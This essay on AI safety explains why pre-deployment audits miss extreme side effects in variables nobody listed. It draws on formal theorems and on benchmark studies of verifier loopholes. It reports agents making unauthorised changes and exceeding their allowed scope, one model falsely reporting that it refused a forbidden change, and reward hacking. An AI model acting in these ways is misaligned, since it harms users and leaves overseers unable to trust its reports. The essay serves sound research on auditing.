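# Finding extreme side effects before deployment when the AI optimiser is more capable than its auditors

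## What are extreme side effects, and what can an audit check before deployment?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes in something its task did not ask it to change. Most side effects are small, but one is extreme when the system drives some quantity far outside the range in which people normally keep it. Developers try to catch such effects before deployment with an audit, a set of tests, measurements and inspections they use to decide whether to release the system. This is difficult when the system is better than its testers at searching for high scores, because it can arrive at outcomes for which nobody wrote a test.

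For example, suppose a company trains a scheduler in simulation to decide which warehouse orders go to which conveyor, when machines run and who packs what. It rewards the scheduler for parcels shipped per hour and the share of orders packed correctly. The warehouse calendar keeps some hours free each week for technicians to clean and repair the conveyors, but the reward doesn't depend on keeping those hours free. Plans that run parcels through them score higher, so training produces a scheduler that leaves no time for maintenance. The company then tests the scheduler over two simulated weeks, and it does excellently on both measures. Some months after it goes live, the conveyors start to seize up.

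The scheduler and its training process together form an *optimiser*, which searches for the policy that scores highest on a given objective. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, here a work plan for every state of the warehouse. The reward for parcels and accuracy is a *proxy objective* because it captures only part of what the company wants. The side effect is the loss of maintenance. Maintenance time is an *omitted variable*, a quantity people care about that the proxy objective leaves out. It is also an *unlisted variable*, one that the audit does not measure because nobody thought of it or somebody judged it irrelevant.

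The breakdowns happened only because maintenance was missing from both the scheduler's reward and the audit. If the company had rewarded maintenance as well as parcels, the scheduler would have had a reason to keep the hours free. If it had only asked its testers to count maintenance hours, the scheduler would have made the same bad plans, but the testers would have seen that the count was zero. In general, a variable goes unnoticed only if both the objective and the audit omit it.

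The best-known example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything it could damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies harmful side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency. The most difficult property for an audit is "exclusivity", meaning whether the side effect stops the system from finishing its task. Designers notice fairly easily when it does, but if the system still finishes the task, as in the warehouse, they typically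 find the side effect hard to identify at design time.

Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, now supply real examples. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that would append one file to another and be safe to run more than once. The agent prevented duplicate text by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. The task's test passed because it checked only the merged file. For each of 150 tasks, the team also wrote a test for one designated harm. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing that harm. The 37% doesn't show how agents perform in ordinary use, because the team searched for wordings that had already led some agent to cause harm, found 1,046, and kept the ones that scored highest for quality.

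*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for email, calendar and ticketing work, though its tasks also contain deliberate traps, such as two messages with the same subject line. Eleven models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The share was 12.8% among runs that reached the user's goal, but those include runs on ambiguous requests, which have no set goal and are counted as successful by default. Among runs that reached the goal on unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

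The two benchmarks show that current systems sometimes pass a test of the task while something else goes wrong, though an emptied file or a stray email is far from extreme. To detect the damage, both teams had to specify beforehand either the harm to look for or the changes that the user had permitted.

### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information and covering the whole organisation. It lists unintended system behaviour as one of four kinds of risk that auditors should cover. For the warehouse, it is enough to use "audit" more narrowly, to mean a check on whether one system is safe to deploy. The *auditor* is whoever designs and runs that check, whether a person, a team or another AI model.

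Such an audit has five steps, which roughly match a procedure in the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models. The procedure is in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

| Step | In the warehouse | In the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Parcels per hour, order accuracy | Compile a list of risks |
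| Choose the test situations | Two simulated weeks of ordinary orders | Develop scenarios for each risk |
| Run the system | Let the scheduler plan the two weeks | Evaluate the model |
| Compare with thresholds | Better than the old schedule on both measures | Apply acceptance criteria, with a safety margin |
| Decide | Deploy | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

Most of what an audit can discover depends on the first two rows, because careful work in later rows cannot make up for a variable that nobody chose to measure. The safety margin, for example, makes the threshold stricter for the listed risks, which is sensible if the tests understate them, but it has no effect on a risk missing from the list. An audit can also miss a risk because nobody included the relevant test situation. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping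 on her floor in South Korea, and they say the problem came to light only after the product went on sale in Asia.

Auditors work from a list almost by definition. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a review of machine-learning auditing, says that an audit by definition requires a baseline fixed in advance, such as a technical specification or a law. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask for a specification that auditors can quantify. The list also has to be limited, or nobody could finish the audit. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for working auditors, puts a comprehensive assessment at roughly ten to thirty subcategories of risk and is designed for a bounded scope rather than exhaustive coverage.

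Some guidance leaves the choice of measurements to the organisation that uses the system. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a four-stage method that starts from the organisation's own objectives. Larry Marks, a risk consultant, welcomed this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). He recommends that managers ask four questions about any evaluation before they rely on it, the last being "What didn't we test?" That is the right question for the warehouse, but the company could have answered it only if it had thought of maintenance.

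### The argument, and how to dispute it

The worry about extreme side effects rests on an argument with four steps.

1. Optimisation moves omitted variables. If changing a quantity outside the objective raises the score, the optimiser will tend to change it, sometimes to an extreme.
2. Audits check listed variables.
3. A more capable optimiser reaches outcomes outside the auditor's list.
4. A passed audit is therefore weak evidence about extremes in unlisted variables.

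Each of these is open to dispute.

Amodei and colleagues give the usual argument for the claim about optimisation. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so the system may badly disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) writes that such a system will "often" set the unconstrained variables to extreme values. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this is not obviously true. It is likely when the system maximises a quantity and so pushes it to unusual values, but less clear when the system only has to reach a plausible value. For example, a scheduler that only had to match last year's output might never touch the maintenance hours.

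Auditors do more than check listed variables. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". An auditor can also list what the system may change and count every other change as a violation, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does for its simulated office. The underlying rule, that everything the task did not ask to change stays as it was, is called a *frame condition*. It is easy to apply where software records every change, but much harder in a warehouse, where changes such as wear on a bearing are not logged.

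Step 3 depends on the *capability gap*, meaning the difference between the outcomes the optimiser can find and those the auditor can imagine or produce in tests. The gap matters less if the auditor measures the right quantity. An auditor who counts maintenance hours will notice their loss even without having foreseen the plan that used them up. There is also some evidence that weaker auditors can find some of the harms that stronger systems cause. Every agent that Chen and colleagues evaluated was stronger than all the models they had used to write the tasks and harm tests, and the agents still caused the designated harms in 58% of cases. The benchmark cannot show how many harms the weaker models missed, because it counts only harms for which a test exists.

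The conclusion in step 4 can be put more exactly. A pass multiplies the odds that an unlisted variable sits at an extreme by the ratio

P(pass | extreme) / P(pass | no extreme).

If the ratio is close to 1, the pass is almost no evidence either way. In the warehouse it is probably above 1, because the stolen hours raise parcels per hour and so make a pass more likely. A brilliant result should therefore have made the testers slightly more suspicious. If they had simulated six months, with realistic wear on the conveyors, breakdowns would have reduced parcels per hour, a listed variable, and the ratio would have fallen below 1. Step 4 therefore holds best where the unlisted variable does not affect the listed ones during the test. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid. That would help here, because the finding "faster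 and no less accurate, over two simulated weeks" was true, but the company read more into it.

### Concealment and budget

The argument applies even if the system hides nothing. The scheduler behaves identically in the test and in the warehouse. Its plans for the two simulated weeks have parcels running through every maintenance slot, and any tester who opened the plans would have seen this. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, by contrast, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a case of a manipulated test, the cars' software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test ended. Amodei and colleagues classify side effects as accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design.

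The two problems call for different precautions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest, which they consider out of reach for now, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company under audit. Even at that level, an honest company with an honest scheduler could pass after the scheduler had cut all maintenance hours, if the auditors didn't check those hours. A system that behaves well only during tests could pass even if the auditors checked every relevant variable. A real system could have both faults.

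Reward hacking is a different problem. Amodei and colleagues use the term for cases in which the system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The scheduler in the example is not reward hacking, because it does ship the parcels. It would be if it marked them as shipped while they sat on the floor.

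Capability is what a system or an auditor can find at all, while budget is the number of attempts it gets. A scheduler that can only reorder parcels within fixed shifts will never change the maintenance hours, however many plans it tries, but one that can edit the calendar might change them within a few attempts. The distinction is not sharp, because blind trial and error would eventually find the same plan in a small enough calendar, though it would take far too long with a realistic number of possible plans.

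Auditors can do only a limited number of runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what AI developers disclose about their tests, records 10 to 50 attempts in one developer's cybersecurity evaluations. Suppose a side effect has a one-in-fifty chance of appearing in each run, independently of the others, and the auditor measures the variable it affects. The probability of missing it is 0.98^10, or about 82%, with ten runs, about 36% with fifty, and under 2% with two hundred. More runs therefore make an auditor more likely to find rare effects on the variables they measure. They don't help an auditor who measures only parcels and accuracy to find that the scheduler uses up the maintenance time, even though this happens in every run. Extra runs would only make the estimates of parcels and accuracy more precise.

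## Why does optimisation push omitted variables to extreme values?

Russell claims that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining unconstrained variables to extremes. In the warehouse, if we count just parcels, accuracy and maintenance time, n is 3 and k is 2. Russell compares the outcome to the story of King Midas but does not prove the claim. Whether it holds depends on how the omitted variables connect with the rest.

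It is normal for k to be smaller than n. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it has no clause for rotten peas or for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward functions have similar gaps because designers may not think of a circumstance, may find it too much work to specify, may not yet be able to express it in a form the system can learn from, or may plan to add it later. The paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

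### The linear case

Russell's claim is easiest to see in linear programming, a method for choosing quantities when each unit adds a fixed amount to the objective and counts a fixed amount toward each limit. In an example from the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a serving of corn costs 18 cents, milk 23 cents and wheat bread 5 cents, and the diet must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A. With no cap on servings, the cheapest diet is ten servings of milk, about twelve of bread and no corn, for $2.91. Milk is the cheapest source of vitamin A and bread the cheapest source of calories, so adding any corn would raise the cost.

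The solution is lopsided because the limits enclose a region of feasible diets with flat sides. Cost falls at a constant rate in one direction, so any diet inside the region can be made cheaper by moving further that way. The search continues until it meets a side, then follows the side to a corner. Sometimes a whole edge ties for the lowest cost, but then its corners are as good as the rest of it. In general, if a linear program with m constraints has an optimum, it has one where at most m quantities are above zero. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls the first large computation of this kind, done in 1947. It had 77 foods and nine equations, so a corner solution leaves out at least 68 of the foods.

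In the early 1950s, George Dantzig, who had invented the simplex method, used it to plan his own diet after his doctor told him to lose weight. He had data on over 500 foods, limited himself to 1,500 calories a day, and maximised the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt. His doctor explained that a limit had seemed unnecessary because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt.

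The vinegar came from an error in the data, but salt was an omitted variable in Russell's sense. Neither the objective nor the limits included it, and it went to an extreme because the bouillon cubes that raised the score contained it. When Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, the program switched to two pounds of bran, and when he capped the bran, it switched to two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Each cap moved the excess to another food. He noticed every excess in time because it was obvious from the menu, as with the 200 bouillon cubes.

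Real objectives are rarely linear. The tenth extra packer usually adds less than the first, and such diminishing returns keep variables in the objective away from extreme values, but they don't protect variables the objective omits. The objective assigns maintenance zero value whether the warehouse has eight hours of it left or one, so the optimiser will keep cutting maintenance as long as the freed time can produce more parcels.

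### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

The formal result on omitted variables comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which models the state of the world as a list of L attributes. A person's utility U rises with each attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. A resource constraint C limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the machine gradually raises the proxy's value until it can go no higher.

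In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have converged. They call this result unsurprising and point out that the minimum is not necessarily bad.

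Their second theorem says when it is bad without limit. It has two conditions.

- For any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under the first condition, optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below any given level, however poor, if the floor is low enough. This holds for every proxy that rises with its attributes but leaves at least one out, whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

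The first condition can fail. If the company cared only about the sum of parcels, accuracy and maintenance, and the constraint fixed that sum, then moving an hour from maintenance to parcels would leave the company no worse off. The condition holds when people care less about further gains in an attribute they already have plenty of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then the first condition holds under some technical assumptions.

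### A worked example

Let s1, s2 and s3 stand for parcels, accuracy and maintenance, in units chosen so that they always sum to 12. The company's true utility is ln s1 + ln s2 + ln s3, and the proxy is ln s1 + ln s2. Maintenance has a floor of 0.01. The warehouse starts at (2, 2, 8), with a lot of maintenance and little output, and the optimiser moves resources from maintenance to the other two in equal shares. (Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, while the model allows any number, but the mechanism is the same.)

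| Parcels, accuracy, maintenance | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.46, 5.46, 1.07 | 3.40 | 3.47 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the optimiser does what the company would want, because the company started with too much maintenance. True utility rises until all three are equal and then falls, but the company remains better off than at the start until maintenance drops to about 1.07. Nearly all of the damage comes in the last stretch, where the proxy rises by 0.19 and true utility falls by 4.49. A lower floor would make the loss larger, and the loss grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

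Suppose the company tests a weak optimiser that can free up only three or four units of maintenance. Everything improves, including the company's true utility. Even an auditor who could measure true utility directly would find nothing wrong, and would learn nothing about what happens at 0.01. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target in ordinary data does not establish that maximising one maximises the other. Here the proxy and true utility rise together for the first four units and then diverge.

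Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the person ended up worse off than at the start.

The model considers only proxies that leave out an attribute completely, but a designer might include every attribute in a simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at different rates from the person's. Maximising such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the person puts a very low value on even one of those states, some proxy of this kind leads there. Suppose the proxy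 in the warehouse example is ln s1 + ln s2 + w ln s3. Full optimisation then leaves maintenance at 12w/(2 + w). With a weight of 0.1, maintenance gets 0.57 units and true utility is 2.93, which is worse than doing nothing. The company breaks even only when the weight reaches about 0.2. A variable can therefore end up nearly as low as if the designer had omitted it, even when the objective includes it.

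Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not address how likely training is to produce one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is stronger in this respect, because under their conditions every proxy with an omission leads to the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead gives a theorem on how much information a proxy would need to contain.

### Two remedies

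Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the machine could hold every omitted attribute at its current level, which is the frame condition in mathematical form. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. In the worked example, however, utility stays at 3.47, because with maintenance fixed at 8, the other 4 units are already split evenly between parcels and accuracy. They also acknowledge that such a machine would be hard to build, because it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

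Alternatively, the person could step in at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use for the proxy. If the person then builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements.

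In the worked example, sensitivity is 1/s. At (2, 2, 8) it is 0.5 for parcels, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.125 for maintenance, so the right proxy is parcels and accuracy, the same one that later causes the damage. At (4, 4, 4) all three sensitivities are 0.25, and the person should stop. This works only if the machine moves a small distance between checks. If it moves 7.5 units before the first check, only half a unit of maintenance is left by then.

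The two remedies also work together. If the machine holds omitted attributes fixed and the person keeps making a new proxy from the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. From (2, 2, 8), the person might start with parcels and maintenance, which leads to (5, 2, 5), then switch to accuracy and maintenance, and continue this way towards (4, 4, 4).

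The person can choose these proxies only if they know how much maintenance matters and can see how much of it remains. This is realistic if the company omitted maintenance to save effort or meant to add it later. If nobody thought of maintenance, the person has no sensitivity to compare.

### When omitted variables stay put

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute competes for the same resource, but many don't. The colour of the warehouse walls has no effect on parcels or accuracy, so the scheduler gains nothing by changing or preserving it, and its choice between plans that score the same may be arbitrary. Pursuing the objective can also help protect a variable it omits. If conveyors break down within the simulated period, the scheduler keeps some maintenance, but only as much as maximises parcels, which may be less than the company wants for the long-term condition of its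 machines.

Sometimes a rule or a physical limit stops the movement early. If a safety regulation guarantees three units of maintenance, for example, full optimisation ends at (4.5, 4.5, 3). Maintenance is still at its minimum, as the first theorem requires, but the true utility is 4.11, almost as good as the ideal 4.16.

Whether a penalty for moving the variable helps depends on its size. Suppose the scheduler loses a fixed amount of score for each unit of maintenance it removes. Removing maintenance at first raises the proxy score by about 0.5 per unit. This rate drops to 0.25 by the time maintenance reaches 4, and is still about 0.17 at the floor. A penalty of 0.5 therefore prevents any change, and a penalty of 0.25 happens to stop the scheduler at the ideal point. A penalty of 0.1 doesn't change the outcome, because removing even the last unit raises the proxy score by more than that.

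Uncertainty can also give a system reason to avoid extreme states. These states are often hard to reverse, so a system that is still learning how its environment works may do better by keeping its options open. This reason for caution is much weaker in a simulator that the developer can reset after every attempt than in the real world. It also applies only to options that matter to the objective.

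Extremes do little harm if the proxy is never far wrong. Suppose proxy P and true utility U differ by at most ε in every feasible state. Let x be the state that maximises P and y the state that maximises U. Then

U(x) ≥ P(x) − ε ≥ P(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε,

so the company loses at most 2ε compared with the best it could have had. The important word is "every". Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which allow four outcomes. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one in which the trains collide, 0. A proxy that agrees exactly on the first three but assigns 1.0 to the collision is right in three cases out of four, and a system that maximises it crashes the trains.

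### Modest targets and variance

The remaining exception is a target that is easy to meet, such as matching last year's output. Stuart Armstrong raises this exception to Russell's claim in an Alignment Forum post, then argues that it is less secure than it looks.

He imagines an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15, innovative production 30, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world 10^60. An AI that maximises widgets prefers the last. An AI with a target of 15 seems to have every reason to choose efficient production and leave the world alone. But suppose its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and random events push v up and down. Since the average of v² equals the variance of v plus the square of its average, the expected score of a policy splits into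 two parts:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Efficient production makes the second part zero, but the AI can still raise its score by reducing the variance. A variance close to zero is itself an unusual value, and to reach it the AI might build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. Any score that peaks at 15, squared or not, penalises spread because it falls off on both sides.

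The decomposition is correct, but the incentive it reveals is limited. Suppose v averages 15 with a standard deviation of 1, so that the AI loses one point to randomness. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth recovers 0.99 of that point, and total control of the world could add only another 0.01. An AI that maximises widgets, by contrast, gains 9,970 of them by moving from innovation to dominating the industry. Armstrong's drastic outcomes therefore require control to carry almost no penalty. If the objective subtracts even a little for spare machines or extra stock, the AI stops when the next reduction in variance would lose more points than it recovers. The AI must also be able to gain that control, and a scheduler that can only assign orders to conveyors cannot take over a supplier.

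Within those limits, the argument still applies to ordinary systems, though the side effect may differ. Breakdowns make output vary, so a scheduler with a fixed target might add maintenance. It might also keep half the conveyors idle in reserve or turn away unusual orders. Parcel counts and accuracy would look fine in all these cases.

A tolerance band weakens the incentive further. If any output between 12 and 18 earns full marks, and v follows a normal distribution with the same average and spread, v falls outside the band about 0.27% of the time, so perfect control raises the expected score by at most 0.27% of full marks. A strong enough optimiser with nothing else to improve would still pursue that gain. To remove the incentive completely, the designer has to stop rewarding extra certainty beyond some level, which means limiting the optimisation as well as the target.

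## Why do audits miss variables that nobody listed?

To do a task correctly, a system must make the requested change and leave everything else as it was. In program specification, the first requirement is called the *postcondition* and the second the *frame condition*. An audit that tests only the postcondition will pass the warehouse scheduler.

The postcondition, which states what the optimiser must achieve, is usually short. In the warehouse, it covers parcels per hour and order accuracy. The frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged, covers maintenance hours, conveyor wear, packers' breaks, fire doors and more than anyone can list. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty as the *frame problem* in their 1969 paper, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. A description of actions in formal logic has to state both what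 each action changes and what it leaves alone. Without a statement that moving a box leaves the door alone, a program can't conclude that the door is still shut after a robot has moved the box. Ten actions and a hundred facts could require up to a thousand statements, most of them stating that a particular action doesn't affect a particular fact.

Auditors have a similar problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, or every way it might fail, before deployment, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. A precise general definition of safety would help, but Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the field mostly lacks one. Regulations contain numerical rules for some kinds of fairness, whereas much safety research assumes that people will recognise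 unsafe behaviour when they see it. So auditors test the postcondition and whichever frame conditions they think of.

### Abrich's audit of two benchmarks

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested how well two benchmarks for software agents check each condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as payments and music, while WorkArena consists of browser tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace software product. In both, a program called a *verifier* decides whether the agent has completed the task. Developers also use these verdicts as rewards in training, which makes the verifier both the audit and the proxy objective. A variable it ignores is therefore missing from both.

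Abrich borrowed his method from mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. He hand-edited the benchmark's own solution to a task. Some edited versions omitted or spoiled part of the requested work, while others did all of it and added something extra. He ran each version from a fresh start and inspected the resulting data with separate code before calling the verifier. He counted a pass as a false positive only if this inspection confirmed the wrong effect.

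| Edit | Benchmark | Runs graded | Rejected | Other passes | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work missing or wrong | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Work missing or wrong | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The nine other passes in WorkArena were harmless because the form already contained the right value by default. In AppWorld, the edit repeated the solution's last write, meaning its last change to stored data. Abrich's counters recorded no added write in the 33 passes there, but he did not compare the stored values, so he left these passes unconfirmed. The repeat did add writes in the remaining 15 runs, and the verifiers missed it in six of them.

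The verifiers checked the postcondition strictly. In another 118 runs, Abrich gave them the correct solution to a task with one detail changed, such as the amount or the recipient, and they rejected all 118.

The six false positives in AppWorld come from two task templates with three variants each. In one template, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, and the edited one sends the last request twice. The tests include some frame conditions, such as checking which database tables changed and whether the older requests are intact. They also match each new request to an expected share, but they match by receiver, so the duplicate merges with the original, and no test counts the requests. In the other template, the agent adds the same song to a queue twice.

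WorkArena includes a check for the frame condition. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, and the verifier gives no reward if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier only once, after submission, all 36 valid runs with an extra field changed passed.

Abrich then called the verifier after every field entry. It caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first and in all 4 that filled a drop-down menu last, but in none of the 8 that filled a text field or a link to another record last. Abrich thinks it missed these because the browser reports a change to such a field only when the user leaves it, which here meant clicking "submit". Listing a variable is therefore not enough if the evidence disappears before the verifier reads it.

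The study has several limits. It has a single author, whose company develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect. He wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, and he acknowledges that the contrast between the two kinds of edit partly reflects where he looked. Variants of one template nearly always received the same verdict, so the six false positives in AppWorld are closer to two independent findings. The 36 false positives in WorkArena involve only 12 fields on two kinds of form. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result.

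The counts also don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request call twice, but all 29 had failed the task. A separate audit by S. Sun, described by Abrich, gives the pattern some support. Sun planted 110 harmful changes in the final states of tasks from three benchmarks, and the official evaluators rejected 100. The ten they missed were all collateral changes, but all came from one benchmark.

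### Patching one variable at a time

Both gaps were easy to close. In WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page, and the repaired verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. In AppWorld, he added a count check to each template's tests. Each coworker who owed money had to receive exactly one new request, and the song queue had to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

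He then tried the new AppWorld tests on 17 older runs by real agents. The new tests passed the same 13 runs as the original tests. Twelve of those runs had made the same changes as the correct solution. In the thirteenth, the agent had queued the right songs but also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. Neither version of the tests caught this, because the added check counted only songs in the queue. A check on the player would catch it, but another agent might change something else that the tests don't check, such as the volume.

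*VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a method for improving the evaluators of agents' work over several rounds, and it contains a similar case. An early evaluator accepted a result with eleven extra placeholder files, and the next version added a check for them. Here too, the new check covered a kind of change that had already appeared.

How much a patch helps depends on why the side effect happened. The duplicate payment request earns the same reward as the correct run, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Each new check for such accidents removes one type of error without making the others more likely. The scheduler, however, gains parcels by taking time from elsewhere. If the company protects maintenance, the scheduler has an incentive to take the packers' breaks instead, much as Dantzig's program replaced bouillon cubes with bran.

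### Comparing the whole state

An auditor could instead record everything before the run and again afterwards, and treat every difference as a violation unless the task calls for it. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for 224 tasks in copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They save all the database tables at the start and the end of a run, then compute three sets:

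- added rows = after \ before
- deleted rows = before \ after
- modified rows = pairs with the same identifier but different contents.

(The backslash means "everything in the left set that is not in the right one".) Each difference must either match a change that the task's author expected or be in a field that the author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If there is any other difference, the agent fails the task, however well it did the rest.

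This requires a lot of control over the software. Every run has to start from the same state, nobody else can be writing to the database, and the auditor needs to read all of it. Pysklo and colleagues had to build their own copies of the services from public documentation. Whoever writes a task must also be able to list every legitimate change, which is difficult if the task has several good solutions.

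In return, the auditor no longer needs to guess what might go wrong. A complete comparison would have caught the second payment request, the music and the extra form fields without a separate check for each. The auditor still needs a list of permitted changes, but if a legitimate change is missing from it, a good run fails and somebody investigates. With a list of checks, the system passes when a variable is missing, so nobody notices the omission.

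### What these comparisons have found

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the difference. Khurdi ran nine language models on 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and compared the whole database after each run with a list of permitted changes. In one task, the agent needs a company board's approval before making a change, so it should stop and wait. The benchmark's original verifier checks whether a related incident has been reopened and whether the change request's status is unchanged.

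In Khurdi's published records, agents made forbidden changes in 58 runs of this task. In 37 of these they altered the status, and the original verifier failed every run. In the other 21 they altered only other fields, usually a description, a plan or a note, and the verifier passed every run. Khurdi counts these edits because the agent bypassed the required approval, though some readers may not consider an edited description serious damage. Whatever the severity, the verifier caught the forbidden changes in these runs exactly when the agent had altered a field it checked.

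Reading the agent's own account would not have been a reliable substitute. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, made the forbidden change but reported refusing, though Khurdi found this pattern mainly in the Llama family.

The damage was also intermittent, with no model damaging the data in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, damaged data on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage neither very rare nor certain, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use.

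Side effects also seem to be more common where records are connected. In the simulated office of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the target was largely isolated. They did so in 22.1% of runs when the target belonged to a series, thread or similar structure, and in 21.0% when related records existed in another tool. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not be the cause.

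An audit can also hide the problem by telling the agent what it is authorised to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) built 500 harmless coding scenarios in two versions, one with a statement of what the user had authorised and one without it, and measured how often agents exceeded the authorised scope across about 7,500 runs. On matched scenarios, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, did so in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Qu concludes that an agent given the statement follows the text and stops inferring the limits of its task. An auditor who states the authorised scope in the instructions may therefore get a perfect result that is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when users don't state it.

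### Where the comparison fails

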